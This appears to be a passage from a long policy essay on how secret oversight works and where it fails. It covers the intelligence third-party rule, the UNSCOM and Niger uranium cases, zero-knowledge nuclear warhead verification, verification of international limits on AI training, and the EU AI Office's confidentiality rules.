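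Still, secret oversight was not enough in the telephone case. The court had been approving the programme for seven years, and the committees had known about it for much of that time. In a 2020 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board noted that the legal interpretation faced wider scrutiny only once the programme was public. Within two years of the leak, the board and an appeals court had rejected that interpretation and Congress had ended the collection. Publicity meant that lawyers with a reason to oppose the programme could argue against it, and voters could press representatives who had never seen the briefing paper.

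Cleared reviewers work best on facts that have to stay secret, such as what an agency did with a particular file, but they are a poor substitute for public argument about what the law permits. They also need a way to warn others when the officials they are criticising control publication. A fixed publication deadline is not enough if the government can miss it without consequence, as it did in September 2026. A stronger rule would let a court publish its own legal conclusions after the deadline, with operational details removed, unless the government persuaded a second panel of judges that a specific passage would cause serious harm.

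## Intelligence shared across borders: the third-party rule and the UN inspectors in Iraq

Under the third-party rule, whoever supplies an intelligence report decides who else may see it and how they may use it. A national overseer with clearance to read every secret its own country produces may therefore still be unable to read a report from abroad. According to *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a study by the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency, most parliamentary oversight committees in EU countries could not see classified information from foreign services.

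Suppose intelligence service A taps a telephone and hears that a shopkeeper in country B has met a bomb-maker. It sends service B a report, marked to forbid B from passing it on without A's permission. B puts the shopkeeper on a watch list, and police stop him at the airport. He complains to B's oversight body, which asks B for the file. B hands over its own notes and the watch-list order but withholds A's report. It asks A for permission to show the report to the oversight body, and A refuses.

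B's overseer now knows what B did to the shopkeeper but not whether B had a good reason. A's overseer can read the report and check whether the tap was legal, but it cannot see what B did with the information, and its mandate may not cover foreigners. Secrecy laws usually stop the two overseers from discussing the case. If A's translator misheard the name, neither overseer is likely to find out.

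### The list that Germany's parliament could not read

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched traffic from an internet hub for the NSA, using telephone numbers, email addresses and other search terms the Americans supplied. After the Snowden leaks, the press reported that the targets included Germans and European institutions. The BND switched off around 40,000 of several million search terms, according to DW's *A victory for mass surveillance?* (2016). In March 2014 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, opened an inquiry.

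The inquiry asked for the lists of search terms. The government sought American consent but did not get it, because Washington considered the inquiry a third party. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), the government then suggested a compromise in which a trusted expert would read the lists instead. The inquiry agreed and wrote a questionnaire for him. The expert, a retired federal judge named Kurt Graulich, counted the search terms the BND had rejected and sorted them by type of target, such as German embassies, EU institutions and members of European governments. The unclassified version of his report named none of the targets.

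Two opposition parties sued for the lists and lost. The court found that Graulich's report did not satisfy the inquiry's right to the evidence, but that Germany's need for foreign intelligence outweighed that right. The United States had already warned of consequences if Germany handed over the lists. The judges thought the names of individual targets were mainly of "general and political interest". They underrated the names' importance, because without them the inquiry could not check how Graulich had sorted the lists or ask a targeted company what the Americans might have wanted from it.

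The government also refused to give the list to the G 10 committee, the permanent body that supervises surveillance. The committee went to court for it too and lost on technical grounds, according to the Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016).

### Is an overseer a third party?

The services have sensible reasons for the rule. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, a chapter of the EU study, explains that the rule protects sources and helps services trust each other. The rule also helps prevent false confirmation. If service A sends a report to both B and C, and B then passes it to C without saying where it came from, C may think that two services have found the same thing. Services obey the rule, though no court enforces it between them, because a service that breaks its promises can expect to receive less intelligence.

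Critics reply that an overseer is not a third party, because it belongs to the state that received the report and its staff must keep the same secrets. Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden take this view of their own overseers. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner warned in 2015 that treating overseers as third parties would subject oversight to "an effective veto by foreign bodies".

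In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let the service supplying the intelligence decide who counted as a third party. But in a later case about the BND's surveillance of foreigners, another panel of the court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) that the third-party rule must not obstruct legal oversight. The judges reasoned that the rule is only a practice based on agreements between services, and that the government can influence those agreements. Germany had to keep the promises it had already made, but it also had to design its oversight bodies and future agreements so that foreign services would no longer treat those bodies as third parties.

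The judges required strict secrecy in return. The new overseers had to be outside Parliament and could report criticism to it, and so to the public, only in abstract terms. Germany set up such a body, the Independent Control Council, in 2022. This model would help the shopkeeper, because someone independent could read A's report, but it would not help members of parliament, who remain third parties.

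The court noted that overseers in other countries, including Britain, already had full access to their services' files. Britain still receives a great deal of foreign intelligence, so the services probably exaggerate the risk of showing reports to a small body with clearance. The risk is higher with a parliamentary inquiry, whose members belong to rival parties and have more reason to leak.

### What overseers can tell each other

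A national overseer with full access to its own country's intelligence services still sees only one side of their exchanges with foreign services. In 2015, oversight bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland started a joint project on how their countries' services exchanged data about foreign terrorist fighters. Each body investigated its own country's services, and they met regularly to compare methods and findings, but they exchanged no classified information.

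Five European intelligence oversight bodies described the results in a joint statement, *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018). None of the five had an explicit legal basis for sharing data with another overseer. They repeatedly found that they could not discuss things all of them already knew, such as the content of agreements between their services. Some information was public in one country and confidential in another. The bodies warned of an "oversight gap", particularly where one country's overseer may protect only its own citizens and residents and no other overseer can review what happens to foreigners' data.

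The five bodies made two modest proposals. Overseers should at least be able to discuss the agreements between their services. They could then also share any information the services had already shared with each other. There seems to be no good objection to the second proposal when both overseers have clearance, because both services already hold the information. Under it, the overseers in the shopkeeper's case could read the same page and compare what each service had done.

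Britain's surveillance watchdog, IPCO, welcomed the statement and promised to contribute in *Strengthening oversight* (2018). Progress has been slow, however. Thorsten Wetzling, who studies intelligence oversight, finds cooperation among European overseers far less advanced than cooperation among the services. Many overseers also tell the public little about intelligence sharing. Privacy International wrote to oversight bodies in more than 40 countries and received replies from 20, according to its report *Unregulated intelligence sharing poses substantive risks to human rights* (2018).

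The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, have an unusually close intelligence alliance, and the bodies that oversee their intelligence agencies have their own council. The original charter of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024) called for transparency "to the largest extent possible". But it accepted that what members could share might depend on agreements between the agencies, so the agencies could limit how far their own overseers cooperated. Members agreed on a revised charter in 2025.

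The council publishes a short summary of its annual meeting. The 2025 summary (Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, 2025) lists the speakers and topics of four days in London. British and Australian members presented a case study "involving shared interests", but the summary omits what the case was about and whether anyone had broken a rule. IGIS New Zealand's *Who we cooperate with* links to six earlier summaries, going back to 2018. The council could tell the public much more without exposing an operation, for example by reporting how many joint reviews its members have carried out and how often the third-party rule has stopped one. Its next meeting is due in Wellington in December 2026.

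### Rules that became lawful once the public could read them

British courts asked whether the rules on sharing intelligence could be secret. After the Snowden leaks, Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance. They feared that GCHQ was getting messages from the NSA that it would have needed a warrant to intercept itself. The government would neither confirm nor deny this, so the tribunal considered whether such sharing would be lawful if it was happening.

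The tribunal examined the agencies' internal rules for these requests in a closed hearing without the groups. The government then agreed to disclose a summary of only a few paragraphs. Under the rules, an agency could ask a foreign government for unanalysed intercepts if a British warrant already covered the communications and the agency could not obtain them itself. Without a warrant, it could ask only in exceptional circumstances, with a minister's personal approval, and if the request was not a deliberate attempt to get around British law. It had to protect whatever it received as carefully as its own intercepts.

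On 5 December 2014 the tribunal ruled that these arrangements were lawful, taking the new disclosures into account. On 6 February 2015 it ruled that they had been unlawful before the disclosures. This was its first decision against the intelligence agencies since it opened in 2000.

Both rulings concerned the same safeguards. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", and the public must be able to find out roughly what that law permits. People could not find this out while the safeguards were secret, however good the safeguards were.

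The government played down the February ruling because it did not require GCHQ to change its practices. The groups objected that a few paragraphs released during a lawsuit should not have been enough to make the system lawful. They had the better argument about the past, because the summary identified no target or technique and the government could have published it years earlier. The disclosure was still useful because lawyers could now argue about whether the safeguards were strong enough.

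In June 2015 the tribunal also found that GCHQ had mishandled communications it had intercepted from two of the groups. The tribunal named one as the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, then wrote just over a week later to say it had meant Amnesty International. Neither organisation could have spotted the mistake, because the evidence was secret.

On 25 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government approved the warrants. But it accepted the rules on requesting intercepts from foreign services, by 12 votes to 5. The judges relied on a public code of practice, which by then included the safeguards from the Liberty case.

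The court said that a state needs clear public rules on such requests, so that its services cannot use a foreign partner to evade their own law. It also required independent supervision and a way to review requests afterwards. An overseer can hardly supervise the use of foreign intercepts if it may not see them, so the judgment supports the argument that overseers are not third parties.

The other case, *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, dealt with intelligence sent abroad. Swedish law did not require officials to consider an individual's privacy before sending intelligence to a foreign partner, and the court held that this was one of three faults that made the system unlawful. Another was that people who asked whether Sweden had intercepted their communications could not get a decision with reasons. Neither judgment gives the oversight bodies in the sending and receiving countries a right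 to compare their files.

### UNSCOM and the eavesdropping in Iraq

International inspectors also depend on intelligence from governments, and those governments may want something in return. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied, while the IAEA handled nuclear weapons. Because Iraq hid much of what it had, UNSCOM relied on governments for satellite images and reports from defectors, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. Governments also lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and paid their salaries.

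UNSCOM also briefed the governments that supported it, mainly to keep their support, according to a May 1998 workshop presentation recorded by Feakes. Participants at the workshop thought that states gave UNSCOM intelligence largely because the Security Council had made it operationally independent.

From 1996 some UNSCOM inspectors carried radio scanners during inspections, hoping to hear Iraqi guards order the removal of weapons or documents. UNSCOM needed help from American, British and Israeli intelligence to decode and translate what they recorded. The Iraqi units suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

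On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The *Post* wrote that advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, thought they had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. In March the *Post* described a separate operation, unknown to UNSCOM, in which American technicians had hidden equipment in the inspectors' video monitoring system that could intercept Iraqi military communications.

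Richard Butler, the Australian who then led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country. The State Department acknowledged helping UNSCOM but denied working with it to undermine Iraq's government. Annan's spokesman said the secretary-general had heard only rumours.

The newspapers relied mainly on unnamed officials, but different people told several reporters similar things. Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use inspections to learn where Saddam Hussein was. Ekéus had built UNSCOM and had little reason to discredit it, so his account makes it likely that the Americans used the inspections for purposes beyond disarmament. It is much less clear how much UNSCOM's leaders knew.

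The inspections had already ended when the reports appeared. Iraq had stopped cooperating in the autumn of 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. But the reports made it very hard to send UNSCOM back. The bombing had hit some of the security units that UNSCOM had been studying, which made Iraq's old accusation of spying more believable. Russia wanted Butler removed, and he left when his contract ended in June 1999.

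Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma explains why UNSCOM had to convince governments that it could keep their secrets. It also had to convince Iraq that it was not collecting secrets for those governments, and accepting their help made this much harder.

### How UNMOVIC changed the arrangement

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, took charge of it the following March. UNSCOM had borrowed inspectors from governments, but UNMOVIC hired its own from a wider range of countries and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, so that they worked only for the UN. The weapons specialists whom governments had lent to UNSCOM were hard to recruit, and critics in the United States complained that the new inspectors lacked experience.

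Blix also insisted that UNMOVIC would accept intelligence from governments but would not trade its own findings for it. Governments would learn the results from UNMOVIC's reports to the Security Council, like everyone else.

Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002. Blix later said the inspectors had visited about three dozen sites on intelligence tips, found something at only three, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any. UNMOVIC could report the failure of these tips more credibly because it did not rely for its staff on the governments that had supplied them.

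The reforms did not guarantee that governments would share everything. In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not told the inspectors about 21 of the 105 sites it had considered most suspicious, although senior American officials had assured Congress otherwise. There is no good evidence that UNMOVIC's one-way rule was the reason. American forces found no stockpiles after the invasion, so the inspectors would probably have found none at those 21 sites, which would have been useful to know before the war.

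### The uranium documents from Niger

In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently sought large quantities of uranium from Africa. The IAEA had been asking for evidence of this since December. On 4 February the United States gave the agency copies of documents that appeared to record a uranium sale from Niger to Iraq.

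Agency staff soon found serious errors. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Security Council in a public meeting that the documents were "not authentic" and that the allegations based on them were unfounded. He said his staff had compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government, and that outside experts agreed. He did not name the countries that had supplied the documents.

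This was a good way to disclose a finding based on secret evidence. ElBaradei gave the conclusion and enough of the method for others to judge it. Exposing a forgery did not endanger a genuine source inside Iraq or Niger. He also spoke while governments were still deciding what to do. His statement discredited one of the most alarming claims about Iraq and showed that the agency would contradict its most powerful member. In July, after a former American ambassador described his own inquiries in Niger, the White House admitted that the uranium claim should not have been in Bush's speech.

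The disclosure could not prevent the war, which began less than two weeks later. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The American case also relied heavily on chemical and biological weapons, which were unrelated to the Niger documents. The agency had no power over a government that had decided to invade.

The American embassy in Rome had received the documents in October 2002, and a State Department analyst had quickly suspected that they were fake. If the agency had seen them then, it could have exposed them before Bush's speech. American investigators later concluded that earlier reports from a foreign intelligence service had drawn on the same forgeries. One false story had been mistaken for separate pieces of evidence, which is the error that the third-party rule is supposed to prevent.

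The rule also kept part of the evidence from being tested. Britain maintained that its claim rested on other intelligence, but the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said in July 2003 that the intelligence had come from a foreign service and was not Britain's to pass on. In 2004 an official British review called the claim well-founded, but it described the intelligence only in outline, so outsiders still cannot check whether that intelligence was independent of the forgeries.

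## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Britain could not prove its claim about uranium from Africa without showing the intelligence behind it. Countries that promise to dismantle nuclear warheads have a similar problem. Inspectors need to know that the sealed containers hold real warheads. Measuring the radiation would help, but it would also reveal how much plutonium a warhead contains and how its designers arranged it. Governments guard these details, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other countries to build weapons. Since the 1990s, physicists have been designing instruments to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing how it is built.

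### A machine that answers yes or no

An information barrier is a combination of equipment and procedures that hides a measurement and shows inspectors only whether an item passed. The host country must be sure that no secrets get out, and the inspectors must be sure that the displayed result is genuine (Tolk 2007, *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*).

In September 1996 Russia, the United States and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative, a project to put material from dismantled weapons under permanent inspection. Thomas Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties first looked for a measurement that would not pick up any secrets. They found none, so they settled on an information barrier. They also decided that inspectors would confirm only that a container held weapons plutonium,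 because trying to prove that it held a warhead or part of one would have raised much greater security concerns.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the machine that the three parties designed. It checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether there is less than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons, and whether the plutonium weighs more than an agreed minimum. Detectors inside a shielded chamber measure gamma rays and neutrons, and a simple computer compares the results with the agreed limits. The computer has no hard drive and keeps secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a security circuit cuts the power.

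A Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov built a machine that checks for plutonium and shows the result with red and green lights, and demonstrated it to Americans and Russians in June 2009. The machine required at least 2 kilograms for a green light, according to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that once the two sides agree on such a threshold, the host country knows exactly what the machine will miss. If a warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium (an invented figure), the host could remove 1.5 kilograms and still get a green light.

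### Why each side feared the machine

The machine measures the secret, so the host worries that a concealed chip or a stray radio signal will leak it. Inspectors worry that the host has rigged the machine, which the host normally keeps between visits. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor, warned in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who controls everything can build "a machine that always gives you a green light".

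The designers of the trilateral machine tried to reassure inspectors by giving it two modes. In open mode, inspectors test it on unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In secure mode, they see only a yes or no result. The measuring equipment's only connection to the security switches is its power supply, so it should behave the same way in both modes. But inspectors can test the machine only on unclassified samples, which may be quite unlike real weapons material, so they cannot easily rule out a hidden switch that responds only to that material.

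Secrecy also made ordinary faults harder to find. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode that never appeared in open mode. Langner and colleagues report that engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because the barrier hid the diagnostic information along with the secrets.

Russia and the United States ended the initiative in 2002 without signing a verification agreement. Shea blames waning political interest under Presidents Bush and Putin. The project's working group reported that it had found no technical obstacle, though its members were judging their own six years of work. By contrast, Glaser and Kutt (2018) wrote in *Vintage Verification* that almost 30 years of research had produced no widely accepted system, and that it was hard to show that a machine had no hidden switches.

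Glaser and Kutt built their own prototype around an Apple IIe, an early home computer with a processor from the 1970s. The processor's designers did not know that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to sabotage it. The processor is also so simple that an extra function would be hard to hide, and enthusiasts have published its design in detail, as noted in the summary of a 2017 talk at the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. But such an old processor limits what the machine can do.

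### Hiding the measurement inside the detectors

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In this method, a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead and hits a set of detectors behind it. Some parts of the warhead block more neutrons than others, so the pattern on the detectors works like an X-ray picture of the weapon. To hide this picture, the host secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand. This preload gives each detector as many counts as a true warhead will block. When the inspectors put a true warhead in the beam, every detector reaches the total it would have reached without the preload and with nothing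 in the way.

An example with three detectors and invented numbers shows how this exposes a fake.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts with nothing in the beam | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Counts that pass through a true warhead | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| Secret preload | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| **Final reading for a true warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Counts that pass through a fake | 300 | 800 | 450 |
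| **Final reading for the fake** | **1,000** | **1,200** | **1,000** |

Real readings vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, which is 32 here. A reading of 1,030 would be normal, but 1,200 would not. This variation doesn't reveal the picture either. For random counts like these, the variance (a measure of spread) equals the average, and the variances of the preload and the later exposure add up to 1,000 for every detector, whether the preload was 700 or 400.

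A dishonest host could prepare detectors that match the fake, with preloads of 700, 200 and 550. To prevent this, the host must bring two preloaded sets, and the inspectors bring out a reference warhead they already trust. An inspector then chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test. If both sets match the same object, the other object always fails. If one set matches the true warhead and the other matches the fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will pair them wrongly, in which case the fake would read 1,000, 1,200 and 1,000, and the reference warhead would read 1,000, 800 and 1,000. A host who prepared one set for each object would therefore pass one round half the time, but five rounds only once in 32 attempts.

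*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) gives the odds that a host could pass off fakes when ten items are tested together. The host does best by presenting either one fake or nine, with a matching preload for each. The inspectors' random assignment then pairs every item with its matching preload one time in ten. If a wrong pairing still passed 10 per cent of the time because of measurement error, the host's chance of success would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. A second independent round would reduce it to about 0.04.

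### The experiment with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues also tested the method, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors were glass tubes of gel containing liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes keep their bubbles between exposures, which makes preloading possible, and they have no electronics to tamper with.

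The researchers tested one true arrangement of cubes and four fakes, repeating each measurement ten times. The true arrangement's readings varied about as much as chance would predict. Three fakes were obvious: one with the pattern reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. Inspectors might have missed the fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A true item would give readings at least that uneven about 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors who rejected items on this evidence would sometimes accuse an honest host. The researchers suggested repeating the test or using a tighter criterion in such cases.

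The experiment is good evidence that the basic method works, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a skilled cheat, because it used only one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

### The trusted warhead and the failed test

*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records that a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, objected that the method shows only that objects match. If the host presented ten identical empty containers, all ten would pass. Inspectors therefore need at least one warhead they have some other reason to trust. They might choose it at random from a deployed missile and keep it under guard, but the host could have put a fake on the missile years earlier.

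The panel's other main concern was that a failed test reveals secrets. If a real warhead were slightly misaligned, its edges would show up in the readings. If the beam never switched on, the inspectors would see the whole preload, which is the negative of the warhead's picture. Philippe and colleagues see this leakage as a possible deterrent to cheating, but an accident would reveal an honest host's secrets too. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors in a box before reading them, so that nobody could tell which part of the picture each reading came from.

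Sandia has since developed a different device that needs no secret preload. The host puts two objects on opposite sides of a single detector, and a patterned mask rotates between them and the detector. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so the mask lets through from one object whatever it blocks from an identical object on the other side. As the mask turns, the total count stays constant if the objects are identical and rises and falls if they differ.

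*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials. The device flagged mismatched objects about as often as the team's model had predicted. In August 2025 the Sandia team took two versions of the device to Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, and measured two assemblies that resembled warheads but had no explosives or electrical parts. Marleau (2025) says in the project's *Final Summary Report* that both versions could confirm a match and detect a difference. The test plan allowed the team to simulate a matching pair by measuring one object twice, which would be an easier test than matching two separately built warheads.

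The new device still requires a trusted warhead. Marleau also acknowledges that small fluctuations could reveal design details if inspectors saved the data from many measurements. In the procedure his team demonstrated, inspectors see only whether an alarm went off during a measurement, although they may examine the machine itself.

### Checking a rule on AI training

Suppose governments agreed to ban very large AI training runs, or to allow them only after safety tests. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips in a data centre had been used for. The owner would not want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, because anyone who copied them could run the model. The owner would also want to protect the training code.

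*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, which checks how a data centre used its chips. For example, a rule might ban training runs of more than 1 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 6.9 million went on permitted work, only 300,000 remain, which is too few for a banned run. But the owner could spread a run over four months, or across four such data centres, and have 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours to use. Inspectors would therefore have to keep running totals of unexplained hours and include quite small sites.

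The inspectors also need to know that the records are true. The owner could send a sample of its jobs to a separate data centre that both sides trust, where staff would repeat part of each job and compare the results with the records. The code and weights would stay inside that centre. Power meters could provide a separate estimate of how much computing the chips had done. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool this kind of partial check.

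Secured chips could provide more direct evidence. Some AI chips already have a protected mode that runs only approved code and hides the data being processed. A tester could supply secret questions and a company secret weights, and both would see only the score. The tester would also need proof that the company used the same weights in its public product. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist a well-funded government trying to break in. They also describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks whether the chip's memory matches the declared job. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

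A simpler method limits the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors would have to monitor the equipment but would not need to read any code.

The papers give these estimates of how soon each method could be ready:

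| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Immediate, if governments grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Many kinds of violation, including secret data centres | Little preparation needed, but effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
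| Secure processor added to existing chips | Whether a chip is doing the declared job | Under two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Whether records of past jobs are accurate | Not ready, so work must start early | Scher and Thiergart |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether activity matches the declared jobs | Probably possible to evade without substantial further research | Baker and colleagues |
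| Security features inside chips | What code and models the chips ran | Probably possible to evade without substantial further research, and some chips may need replacing | Baker and colleagues |

Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. Their two-year estimate for the secure processor looks optimistic, because Baker and colleagues judge that a cheat could probably still get around similar devices. Governments that want an agreement sooner would have to rely mainly on people. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would bring back the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, although managed access could limit what the inspectors saw.

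None of these technical checks works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Because a few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain, Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Even a perfect check would confirm only that a data centre had followed the rule, and the rule might be a poor one. As training methods improve, developers can produce a more dangerous model with the same number of chip-hours.

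### What outsiders would still have to trust

A zero-knowledge proof normally convinces only the person who chose its random challenges, because that person knows the other side could not have predicted them. Anyone else sees only a record, which the two sides could have invented together. In arms control, however, Marleau and colleagues note that host and inspector may both want to convince third parties that they are not colluding.

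An outsider could learn little from the readings in the worked example. Readings of 1,000 on three detectors are consistent with a true warhead, but the host could get the same result with no preload and an empty room. A journalist who saw the readings would still have to trust the people who watched the test.

The public can take some reassurance from the rivalry between the two governments, since Russian inspectors would have little reason to approve an American fake. But both governments might want a treaty to look successful. In AI, a government that depends on a company's models might not want its inspectors to find a violation. An international body could be more independent, but under the trilateral plan the IAEA's inspectors would also have seen only a pass or fail result.

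Publishing the designs would let outside engineers look for hidden switches and leaks. Marleau's report includes assembly drawings of one Sandia device, and Baker and colleagues want open-source designs for the security features in AI chips. Publication might help someone attack a device, so engineers should have time to fix a newly discovered weakness before announcing it. But the host already knows an agreed threshold, such as 2 kilograms of plutonium, so withholding it would mainly keep the public from knowing how much the machine could miss.

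Publishing test results matters as much as publishing designs. Philippe and colleagues published the result for the fake they almost missed, so any reader can see where the method was weak. The summary report on the Pantex trial gives no error rates and refers readers to a separate report for details. An oversight body that used such machines could publish how often the machines rejected true items and accepted fakes in trials, and how many real inspections ended in a pass, a failure or a breakdown. These figures need not reveal a warhead's design or a model's weights.

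Outsiders would also need evidence that the machine in the inspection room matched the published drawings. Under the protocol that Philippe and colleagues describe, inspectors choose some of the host's detectors for the inspection and can take the others home to test. An oversight body could similarly select spare machines at random, give independent laboratories the ones that had not yet measured anything secret, and publish their findings.

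## The bodies that assess advanced AI today: what they publish and what they withhold

Most of the devices that could check an AI developer's claims without exposing its secrets still need years of research. Until they are ready, the bodies that assess frontier AI models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) have to read developers' private documents or test the models themselves. These bodies then decide how much to tell everyone else, and outsiders' legal rights to find out more vary widely.

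| Body | What it sees | Can outsiders request documents by law? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Developers' safety and incident reports, and the models if it asks for them | Yes, if they are EU citizens or residents |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Unreleased models and details of their safeguards | Yes |
| Scientific panel on AI (UN) | Mostly published research | No |
| International network of AI institutes | Whatever its members share | Only from members whose own laws allow it |

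### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand a developer's technical documentation, test a model and ask for its source code. The Act lets the Commission fine developers that refuse, starting in August 2026. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

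Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect "in particular" trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The words "in particular" mean that the list is not exhaustive, so other interests may also justify confidentiality.

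Article 78 also allows officials to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. These rules reduce the damage a thief could do, but deletion could also destroy evidence that an auditor would need years later to judge whether the AI Office had missed a danger.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, and the Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. Signatories to the code agree to publish summaries of their safety reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

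Developers make these cuts themselves. The summaries would be more useful if developers marked each cut, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does with asterisks. The AI Office could also compare each summary with the full report and announce whether it was fair, without revealing secrets.

Outsiders can ask for the full report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. If a journalist requests a developer's report on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and will usually consult the developer. It can withhold passages whose disclosure would harm the developer's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If disclosure would harm public security, the Commission must refuse without weighing the public interest.

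If the Commission refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider. She can then complain to the European Ombudsman, who makes recommendations, or sue in the EU's General Court, which can read the document and annul the refusal. None of the inspectorates in the earlier cases gives outsiders a comparable right.

In competition cases, the EU courts let the Commission presume that releasing any document from certain investigation files would do harm, without examining each one. This presumption might be the main obstacle for someone requesting a developer's safety report, because the Commission could claim it for AI files too, on the grounds that Article 78 of the AI Act protects investigations. That would be hard to justify for a routine report from a developer that nobody suspects of breaking the law. No EU court appears to have ruled yet on a request for one of these reports.

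### What Britain's institute reports

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers. It has often had access to more than the public version of a model. In a post about its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI said the two American developers had given it "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

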